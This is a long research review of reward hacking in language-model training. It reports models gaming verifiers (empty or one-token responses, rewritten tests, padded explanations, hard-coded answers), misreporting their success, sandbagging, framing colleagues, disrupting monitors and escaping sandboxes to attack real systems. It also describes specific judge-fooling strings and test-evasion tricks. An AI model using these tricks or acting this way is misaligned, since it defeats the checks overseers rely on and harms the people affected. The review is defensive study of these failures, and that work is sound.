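A verifier's agreement with people is almost useless for predicting this weakness. Qwen2.5-72B and Master-RM-7B agree with people about equally well, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts two-thirds of the master keys and Master-RM-7B accepts almost none. As with the "{" exploit, ordinary test responses rarely expose the flaw.

A large model can accept a colon as the answer to a mathematics problem. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model solves the problem itself and then compares the reference with its own solution, ignoring the response. Their best evidence is that when they removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving nothing to solve, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On a set of open-ended questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

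Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. The increase fits the earlier evidence that written reasoning can make a verifier easier to mislead.

The last two rows of the table are fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Another team trained Multi-sub RM on 160,000 judgements, with labels from Qwen2.5-72B. It did not inherit the larger model's weakness, presumably because few of the responses in its training data were empty. For Master-RM, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences from solutions, all labelled incorrect. Ordinary training as a verifier had already removed most of the weakness, and these extra examples removed most of the rest.

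### Why some runs collapse and others don't

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched automatically for responses that fool a judge. They had a model predict how a solution might begin, then tested the most likely strings of one to seven tokens as complete responses. A policy could plausibly write these strings, unlike the gibberish that many automated attacks produce. They tested six general-purpose judges on four datasets, and in 22 of the 24 combinations the strings fooled the judge on more than 90% of the questions.

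That headline number includes every question on which at least one of hundreds or even thousands of strings worked. The median success rate of a single string was 30.3%. The strings were also less effective when the researchers attached them to a wrong solution instead of submitting them alone. At least one of hundreds of strings then worked on 58.1% of questions with Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics judge, and on at most 27.5% with the general-purpose judges.

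Li and colleagues tested more directly whether a policy finds these flaws without help. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with GRPO and used Qwen3-30B as the judge, running the experiment ten times on MATH problems and ten times on GSM8K. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses out of 8,000. Five of the MATH runs and three of the GSM8K runs collapsed. Within each dataset, the runs differed only in their random seed, so chance decided which policies found the flaw before training ended.

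"Collapsed" is a strong word for some of these runs, because the threshold of 200 wrongly accepted responses is only 2.5% of the total. Two of the three GSM8K runs barely exceeded it, with 236 and 275, while the third had 5,629. Across all 20 runs, 88% of the wrong responses that the judge accepted were empty.

The researchers then fine-tuned the judge on 10,000 examples, half of them wrong responses that included the strings they had found. None of the 20 runs with this judge collapsed. The judge accepted 74 empty responses, down from 11,594, even though the search had not covered empty responses. Two of the ten MATH policies still drifted towards very short responses, so improving the judge doesn't guarantee that training will go well.

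Other runs in the same paper show how much depends on the policy:

- Omni-Judge accepted many wrong answers containing codes that imitate the formatting of a chat. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy never wrote such codes, and training against the unmodified Omni-Judge stayed stable.
- A 7-billion-parameter policy trained against the unmodified Qwen3-30B judge got 96, 164 and 191 wrong responses accepted in three runs. It exploited the judge less because it solved more problems, and none of its runs met the definition of a collapse.
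- With general-verifier as the judge, all five runs of the small policy collapsed. When a response broke off before reaching an answer, the verifier invented one in its own reasoning and accepted it.

The last result seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who saw no gaming of general-verifier on three datasets. But their policy was 14 times as large and probably finished most of its responses, so the verifier would seldom have had a missing answer to fill in. Their hybrid also used the verifier only after Math-Verify had rejected a response. A verifier that is safe with one policy can therefore fail with another, even a weaker one.

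Agents that use tools have more places to put misleading text. An agent training on Gaia2, Meta's set of tasks for digital assistants, learned to overwhelm its judge with strings of code.

Process reward models, which score individual steps, may also be open to gaming, a problem that *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examines. If such a model rewards fluent, confident steps regardless of their logic, the flaw is dangerous by the conditions above, because a policy can write such steps on any question, including those it can't solve.

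### Lists that pass as rules

A policy can exploit whatever fixed code leaves unchecked, even though it can't sway the code with persuasive wording. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and labels each one as going east or not. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applies the rule to the same trains and compares the results with the labels.

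A response that lists every eastbound train by name ("train0 goes east", and so on) also gets all the labels right, so the checker accepts it even though it contains no rule. Some responses made the list look like a rule, for instance by saying that a train goes east if it has car0_1 or car10_1, where each name belongs to a single car.

The remedy is to check the response on a renamed copy of the puzzle. If train0 becomes t1 and its red car becomes c1, the rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because the new puzzle has no train0.

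Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary checker as the reward and the other with the renaming check, and scored both models with both checkers throughout. With the ordinary checker as the reward, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. Each model was trained only once, but the gap is large and the reason for it is clear. Under the renaming check, a list that fails never scores above its group, so training doesn't reinforce it.

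The renaming check blocks only shortcuts that depend on names. A contrived rule such as "has a red car, or has exactly three short cars" might fit the given trains by accident and would still pass on the renamed puzzle.

The researchers also gave 1,000 puzzles to finished models and counted the responses that passed the ordinary check but failed the renaming check.

| Model | Lists accepted as rules | Accuracy on the hardest quarter |
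|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 13 | 2% |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1% |

More than 90% of the lists came from the harder half of the puzzles, as one would expect if models use the shortcut when they fail to find a correct rule. GPT-5 mini produced more correct rules and more lists when it reasoned more.

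Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, but their table supports a weaker claim. None of the models without RLVR produced a list, but neither did Olmo-3-32B, which had RLVR, and one model produced almost three-quarters of all the lists. The researchers also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. The comparison between Olmo-3-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B is stronger evidence, since the later model was trained for longer with the same reinforcement learning and began to produce lists. The two controlled training runs remain the best evidence that the checker causes the behaviour.

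### Tests that the policy can edit

A policy can game its tests even more simply if it can edit them. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a small environment to study this. The policy must combine some numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number once. It can edit both the file for its answer and the file containing the test, so it can solve the puzzle, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The training reward is 1 if the test passes. A separate program that the policy can't affect checks the expression against the original puzzle, so the researchers always know the true reward.

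Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though the shortcut was available throughout.

That changed when the researchers first trained models to imitate solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle. The researchers kept every solution that passed its test, a common way to filter such data, so they kept the cheating too. Cheating solutions made up 1.2% of the 15,599 examples. After this stage, the models still almost never cheated. But once reinforcement learning began, several learned to cheat within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96.3% of puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

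The few bad examples caused the cheating, not the imitation stage itself. When the researchers removed those examples and retrained Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, higher than with any other remedy they tried.

The simple model above suggests why a handful of examples can matter. If imitation makes a trick ten times as common, the trick starts to spread about 100 times as fast. It can still be too rare to show up in a test before reinforcement learning begins.

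In a further experiment, the researchers fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that showed cheating. Cheating began earlier when that share was larger. Qwen2.5-3B ended at about 19% cheating when 5% of its examples showed cheating, and at roughly 45% to 52% when 10% or 20% did. But what appears to be the same model had reached about 60% with no examples. The honest examples may have reduced cheating by making honest success more common, which would leave the model less to gain from cheating.

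The examples may also influence which trick a policy learns. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. The two models also differ in size, so this evidence is only suggestive. The gaming also carried over to ordinary programming exercises. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share with hard-coded answers rose from 3% to 38%.

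*Right in the Right Way* (2026) later used the same environment with examples, 10% of which contained cheating, and again found that reinforcement learning on the test result alone quickly led to cheating.

### A retreat and a return

Gaming doesn't always grow steadily. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The models could replace the function that ran the tests, although the prompt never suggested it. A response earned 0.5 points if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test.

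For about the first ten steps, many responses replaced the test function but gained nothing, because the new tests were genuine and the policy's solutions failed them. Over the next 15 steps or so, the policy mostly stopped replacing the tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success. It then went back to replacing the tests, this time with code that only printed a message and so could never fail, and this approach came to dominate its responses. The same three phases appeared with both models in all five repetitions.

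Wu and Tang describe the first phase as failed hacking. The policy may instead have been writing ordinary tests, since language models often add a few to their programs. The reason for the tests makes no difference to the update. Once the policy was writing its own test functions, it only needed to sample one that checked nothing for the hack to succeed.

The researchers suspected that the policy returned to the trick because honest solutions earned too little reward. They first tested this with easier problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving these honestly and never went back to replacing the tests, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, did. The researchers then returned to limiting rewards directly, allowing only a fixed number of correct responses per step to influence the update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to the trick. This is good evidence for the role of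 $q$ in the simple model, because the second test changed how much honest success counted without changing the trick.

By the end of training on the harder problems, Phi-4-mini replaced the tests in 99.9% of its responses and Llama-3.2-3B in 78.9%. When the researchers took away access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy that had never had access.

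These experiments show how gaming develops but provide little evidence of how common it is, because developers can prevent a policy from accessing its tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes running each submitted patch in a separate environment so that changes to the policy's own environment can't affect the verifier. Wu and Tang note that restricting access is usually simpler than their proposed remedy.

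### Seven flawed verifiers, one known truth

The cases so far are hard to compare because they involve different tasks, models and flaws. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained one policy on one task against seven kinds of flawed verifier. The task is to explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the data's destination. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features determined each decision.

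The true reward combines precision and recall. Suppose the system blocked a request because of its destination and contents. An explanation that cites only those two features gets the maximum score. One that cites eight features, including those two, has perfect recall but a precision of 2/8, so it scores 0.4.

Before training, the researchers measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations (0.5 is chance). They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose true reward started at 0.731, for 150 steps against each verifier. Where the table gives two final values, they come from two runs.

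| Verifier | Selection error | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.090 | 0.865 |
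| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses an outdated set of access rules | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |

(The recall-only verifier is an extra test of the same weakness as the one above it, and the paper counts it among the seven.)

With two of the verifiers, the policy learned to pad its explanations by citing nearly every feature, because citing more features can never make an explanation insufficient or lower its recall. In one run, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In the other run with the same verifier, the training reward on new requests reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. The explanations did not get longer in words, so a monitor that tracked only length would have missed the padding.

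The verifier that checked only the decision had the worst selection error but did less damage. The policy's decisions were nearly always right, so all responses in a group usually got the same reward, and 137 of the 150 training steps gave it no learning signal. The verifier with outdated rules did no measurable harm, even though removing a single rule can change 10% of all decisions. It often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations correctly, and GRPO-style training depends mostly on the ranking.

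Arunkumar and colleagues combine these observations in a formula. If $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps on which rewards within a group differ, then

$$\text{loss of true reward} \approx \beta \, s \, u$$

They estimate $\beta$ at 1.81 for verifiers that score too high on average and 0.77 for those that score too low. An overly generous verifier can reward a behaviour that the policy is able to repeat, while an overly strict one mostly fails to reward good responses. The paper's title slightly overstates the case, however. One verifier scored too low and misread features 30% of the time, and the policy trained on it finished at 0.641, as low as in the worst padding run. Strict verifiers still did damage, though less than generous ones for the same selection error.

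When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and models, training against the verifier that invites padding did harm in all ten runs, and clearly so in seven. But the loss was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The ranking of verifiers is therefore more trustworthy than the formula's coefficients.

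One of the repeats also suggests that a policy may be at greater risk when it starts with a higher true reward. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini lost only 0.017 when it began reinforcement learning with a true reward of 0.672. After more preliminary training had raised its starting reward to 0.764, it lost 0.087 with the same flawed verifier.

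## Does gaming a verifier change how a model behaves elsewhere?

A model that learns to game a verifier on one task can also game other tasks. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, a model that had learned to rewrite the test for number puzzles also hard-coded more answers in ordinary programming exercises. A greater worry is that such a model will also do other kinds of harm that no verifier ever rewarded, such as blaming an innocent colleague. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training that reinforces one narrow fault makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations.

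### From minor harm to serious harm

An intermediate case is gaming that does more damage than the gaming the model practised. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* built 8,993 tasks on which a model could game its score, and trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on examples of gaming that caused only minor harm. The model's rate of gaming rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where gaming required significant harm. When the model was trained only on tasks without oversight, its rate rose from 23% to 50% on tasks where gaming meant evading oversight.

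GPT-4.1 learned to game tasks by imitating examples rather than by discovering the tricks through reinforcement learning, and it already gamed more than a quarter of the harmful tasks before that training. Every test task also offered a better score for misbehaving. The experiment suggests that potential harm does little to deter a model that has learned to game tasks, but it doesn't test whether such a model also causes harm when doing so doesn't improve its score.

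### Anthropic's experiment with coding tasks

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether gaming a verifier changes how a model behaves elsewhere in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They trained models on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training environments, where the models could use certain tricks to pass the tests without solving the problem. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this set-up in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026).

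The models could use three tricks: make their answer count as equal to anything it was compared with, end the program before the tests ran, or alter the test report. They learned about these tricks either from their instructions or from earlier training on synthetic documents that mentioned them, such as invented news articles and blog posts. Anthropic's researchers tried several mixtures of these documents with ordinary text.

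After reinforcement learning, the models that had learned to game their tests also misbehaved on six evaluations unrelated to the programming tasks. Three were sets of questions, one about the model's goals, one about its attitude to human control and one taken from an earlier study of emergent misalignment by Betley and colleagues. The other three gave the model a chance to disrupt a monitoring system, frame a colleague or accept a coded offer to escape its developer's control. The synthetic documents alone had not raised the models' average rate of misbehaviour, which suggests that the gaming itself was the cause.

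Anthropic also tried telling the model during training that the shortcut was allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting. Golechha and colleagues suggest this might help because a model may generalise from doing bad things to being "a bad model". If the instructions permit the shortcut, taking it is no longer bad, so the model has less bad behaviour to generalise from. Anthropic's researchers treat permission as a way to limit the consequences of gaming that they fail to prevent, not as a way to stop the gaming.

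### What carried over to open models?

Outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights or Anthropic's training environments, so Golechha and colleagues used four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They trained the models with DAPO on hard competition programming problems that allowed the same three tricks. In one version, they described the tricks in the instructions but asked the model not to use them. In the other, they first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents and left the tricks out of the instructions.

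All four models learned to game the verifier in the first version under most settings. In the second, both Olmo models learned to do so but neither GPT-OSS model did. Misbehaviour elsewhere was much less consistent than the gaming itself. The table shows how often the models that learned to game the verifier misbehaved on four of the evaluations. For the version with instructions, it includes three of the runs with the most serious misbehaviour.

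| Model and source of its knowledge | Betley questions | Alignment questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, instructions | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| Olmo 32B, instructions | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, instructions | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents (first run) | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents (second run) | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
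| Olmo 32B, documents (first run) | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents (second run) | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

Nearly all the misbehaviour is in the last two columns. The most misaligned model framed a colleague 65% of the time but gave a misaligned answer to at most 5.5% of the questions. Golechha and colleagues give that model an overall score of 12.8%, which is the sum of its four rates divided by six, apparently because the two evaluations they dropped still count as zeros. The average of the four rates is 19.3%.

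These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because the researchers also changed the grading. The original judges had marked smaller models' gibberish, evasive answers and academic discussion as misaligned. The new judge, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged only clear bad intent.

In one of Anthropic's controls, training on the documents alone raised the overall misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning, so a high final score doesn't by itself show that gaming caused the misalignment. A better comparison is with models that went through the same reinforcement learning with the tricks disabled. Olmo 32B scored significantly higher than this control. The difference was less clear for Olmo 7B because its control had also become more misaligned. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the instructions, GPT-OSS 120B learned to game its tests,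 but its misalignment score fell.

The benefit of giving a model permission to game the verifier also did not clearly carry over to Olmo 7B. The researchers trained the model six times, with instructions that ranged from forbidding the tricks to requesting them. It learned to game the verifier every time, and soonest when the instructions requested it. It disrupted a monitor and framed a colleague most often when trained with inoculation prompts, which are meant to reduce such behavior. This could be chance, since each wording had only one run. The runs also used a KL penalty, and later runs without one tended to produce more misalignment, so these runs may have been a poor test of whether the prompts reduce it.

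Unexpectedly, models trained with the KL penalty often worked through an honest solution in their written reasoning and then submitted a trick anyway. Models trained without the penalty were more likely to mention the trick in their reasoning. Golechha and colleagues saw this in only a few runs and don't claim to have established the cause. If the pattern holds up, models trained with the penalty may show a low rate of misbehaviour partly because their intentions are harder to detect.

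Golechha and colleagues offer two untested explanations for why the effect was weaker than in Claude. They suspect that three tricks are easy to memorise, and that a wider variety would force a model to learn a general habit of seeking reward. They also suggest that open models may associate gaming with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does.

### Faulty environments in production training

Real training runs are far more varied, drawing on many environments that each consist of a task, a verifier and the software in which the policy works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes how faults in these environments affected the company's own models. Anthropic wrote it after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

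In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. In environments whose instructions mentioned a reviewer, the policy had learned to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, and it began to do the same on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. This is a small example of generalisation in a real training run. The policy had also learned to add excessive disclaimers, which raised a reward meant to encourage honesty, much as policies trained with rubrics learn to add safety warnings. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed training from a checkpoint saved before either habit appeared.

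By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case. In some runs, training had also accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it may teach a model to hide its thinking. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software, set a common specification for rewards, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review.

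During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. That figure includes broken tasks and configuration errors, so the share that a policy could game was probably lower. But the review also missed some faults, and staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

### A model trained on 80 exploitable environments

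The most serious known case of gaming outside a test came in July. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline sandbox and attacked the company Hugging Face while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. Anthropic wanted to know whether gaming during training could produce such behaviour.

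Anthropic researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real environments that earlier policies had gamed or reviewers had found exploitable. They then tested it in simulated cybersecurity exercises, some based on the summer's incidents. Another language model made up the results of its actions, so no real system was at risk. Anthropic reports that the model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems, including those of third parties. In other tests, it was willing to tamper with its own reward and to give dangerous advice to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations.

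The change was severe but appeared mainly where the model had a grader to satisfy or a high score to reach. In evaluations without a clear grader, the model seemed well behaved, and the researchers found no signs of self-preservation or of attempts to gain reward beyond the task. This partly fits Golechha and colleagues' guess about variety, since the model developed a general pursuit of reward but not broad malice. Such a model is hard to catch because it would pass many ordinary alignment tests.

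Anthropic chose all 80 environments for their flaws, but flagged only a little over a tenth of its production mix. The experiment shows what heavy exposure to flawed environments can do, but doesn't estimate the effect of a few flawed environments among many sound ones. Comparing the trained model with the starting model also can't fully separate the effect of gaming from that of further reinforcement learning. A comparison with a copy trained for equally long on sound environments would separate the two. The public models are a partial substitute for that copy because they also went through extensive reinforcement learning.

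Anthropic believes that flawed environments contribute disproportionately to misalignment and may have contributed to its own incidents, but it says they are not the only cause. Its later investigation identified two problems in the incidents: recklessness in pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that it was acting on the real internet. Consistent with Anthropic's caution, the investigation found no single root cause in training for the biased reasoning. Such reasoning did occur during reinforcement learning, but it did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. Of the two problems, recklessness looks more like what the 80-environment model learned.

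### How often do current models cheat?

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, TechRadar, 6 December 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

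| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
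| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Of the 20 models, the seven that cheated least are all from OpenAI or Anthropic. Their order is less certain, since the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. These seven cheated far less than other developers' models. There is less evidence of progress over time, though Opus 5.5 cheated much less often than Opus 5.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes gaming a verifier, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent that was asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

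Other tests from 2026 give much higher rates:

- The non-profit evaluator METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any other public model it had tested. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports, METR could not work out how capable the model was.
- In July, Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Cheating accounted for 37.1% of the passes, although an earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST had found it in only 0.3% of the logs from a similar benchmark.
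- The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

All three predate the newest models, and cybersecurity tasks reward persistence in getting around obstacles, so the three don't contradict Gray Swan's figures. They do show that a model's cheating rate on one test can't be treated as a general property of the model.

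A low rate may also partly reflect a model recognising that it is being tested. In November, peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026) added one line to a task on which models tended to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. On peralice's own unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two tie at 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. In some runs, Fable 5.2 also misreported the numbers its code used, which at first made the cheating look like a grading error. Peralice calls these results very tentative, and the comparison with and without the added line covers a single task.

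Records of real work avoid the artificial setting of a test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that the conversion was complete. The study appeared in August, so it can't show whether the newest models are more honest in daily use.

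## Which defences against gaming have been shown to work?

Researchers have tested most defences on stored responses or finished models, which don't adapt to the defence as a policy in training does. Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that tested a defence during reinforcement learning against errors the policy could learn to trigger, each on one task or a few models. Discriminative verifiers, judges retrained on the strings that fooled them, and checks on renamed puzzles all worked in such tests, but each addresses a known weakness. Developers also have to find other weaknesses before training starts and limit the damage from those that remain.

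### Fuzzing the checker before training

Fuzzing tests software with large numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers. A program takes tasks with known answers and alters the responses, for example by changing a value or adding a second, contradictory answer. The type of alteration determines whether the result is still correct, so nobody has to label it. The checker the developer plans to use and a stricter one then score every response. Where they disagree, the developer looks for the missing rule, adds it and repeats the test with new variations.

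Suppose a user asks for a meeting with Ana at 15:00, and the correct response is a single JSON object (a standard text format for structured data) naming the tool `schedule_event`, the person and the time. Ray tested a checker on 500 wrong calls to tools like this one, adding one check at a time. The counts below are from Ray's test, and the examples apply each check to this meeting.

| Check added | A wrong call that it catches | Wrong calls still accepted |
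|---|---|---|
| Required keys are present | The time is missing | 437 |
| Tool name is right | `send_email` | 374 |
| Argument values are right | 16:00 | 187 |
| No extra keys | An unrequested second guest | 124 |
| No duplicate keys | The time appears twice, as 16:00 and then 15:00 | 62 |
| Nothing except the object | The call sits inside a paragraph of text | 0 |

The first row, which resembles a bare schema check, let through 87% of the wrong calls. The duplicate key is the least obvious fault. Many parsers silently keep the last value, so the checker reads 15:00, but software that keeps the first value would book 16:00.

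The zero in the last row doesn't measure how many correct calls the finished checker would reject, because all 500 calls were wrong. A checker can also have a low error rate without checking anything. When Ray replayed 80 wrong calls through jsonschema, a validation library, it accepted none, but only because it couldn't parse any of them.

The mathematics replay included 40 correct responses as well as 60 wrong ones. Math-Verify accepted 10 of the wrong responses, all of which mentioned the right value without presenting it as the final answer. A stricter checker built on SymPy rejected all 10. Ray presents the added strictness as a trade-off because the SymPy checker could parse fewer responses, but it still accepted all 40 correct ones in this set.

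Ray trained a simple learning program, not a language model, to choose among fixed response templates. It reached a reward of 1.00 with the faulty tool-call checker, but the strict checker accepted only 18% of its choices. This is good evidence that reward alone can lead a learner to exploit these faults when the wrong responses are already among its options. The experiment didn't test whether a particular policy would ever write such responses itself.

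### Hardening the graders of agents

Agents that use tools can read and edit files, which gives them more ways to game a grader. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) uses three language-model agents to harden verifiers automatically. The first tries to pass the task without solving it, the second patches the verifier to block the exploit, and the third confirms that an honest solution still passes. The loop repeats because many tasks have several exploits, and the attacker moves to another when one is blocked. The third agent guards against the problem Rajan found in model-written tests, most of which rejected the correct fix.

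Thaman (2026) measured how much hardening tasks against gaming helps in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives agents multi-step work such as cleaning data or speeding up a program. In one task, the agent had to search a 50 MB log for certain records. OpenAI's o3 found a folder of grader data next to the log and copied the answers from it. After Thaman hid the folder, o3 searched the log.

Thaman tried four measures on 13 models from 2024 and 2025, separately and together:

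| Measure | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomise intermediate outputs, such as file names | 5.2% |
| Verify each step of the work | 4.4% |
| Hide files the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Run the grader outside the sandbox, with strict parsing and protected files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Task success hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. If the four measures worked independently, together they would leave about 1.3%, so they seem to block mostly different exploits.

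These were finished models, whereas a policy in training would make far more attempts and would earn a reward each time it found one of the remaining exploits. On harder versions of the tasks with the same opportunities to cheat, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits.

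### Auditing responses and correcting the update

Some defences accept that the verifier has faults and change the training instead. Moya and colleagues, who proved that the training record alone can't reveal accepted errors, get the missing information from audits. An audit is a trusted verdict on one accepted response. Their method, projected audit correction, adds four steps to a GRPO update:

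1. Select each accepted response for audit with a fixed probability, such as one in four, and find out which of the selected responses are wrong.
2. Use the audited errors to estimate $h$, the direction in which the policy's parameters would move to make accepted errors more likely. With one response in four audited, each error counts four times.
3. Use the verifier's verdicts to estimate $g$, the direction that makes acceptance more likely, and remove the part of $h$ that lies along it:

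$$v = h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g$$

4. Make the ordinary GRPO update, then move the parameters at least as far again in the direction opposite to $v$.

An example with two parameters shows why the third step helps. Let $g = (4, 0)$ and $h = (3, 1)$. Accepted responses are either correct or errors, so the direction that favours correct responses is $g - h = (1, -1)$. A small step along $-h = (-3, -1)$ lowers the probability of accepted errors at a rate of 10, but also lowers the probability of correct responses at a rate of 2. The formula gives $v = (0, 1)$. A step along $-v = (0, -1)$ lowers the probability of accepted errors at a rate of 1 and raises the probability of correct responses at the same rate, because overall acceptance stays the same.

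The guarantee requires a verifier that accepts every correct response and stays the same throughout training. The audits must also be accurate and expose enough of the errors, and the correction must outweigh the reward's pull towards them. Most rule-based checkers fail the first condition because they err mainly by rejecting correct answers.

Moya and colleagues tested the method during training. A small model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a lookup table. The verifier checked only the last pair, and every prompt contained a hint that was right in the last pair and wrong elsewhere, so copying the hint earned the reward. The results table gives averages over five runs of 20 updates.

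| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
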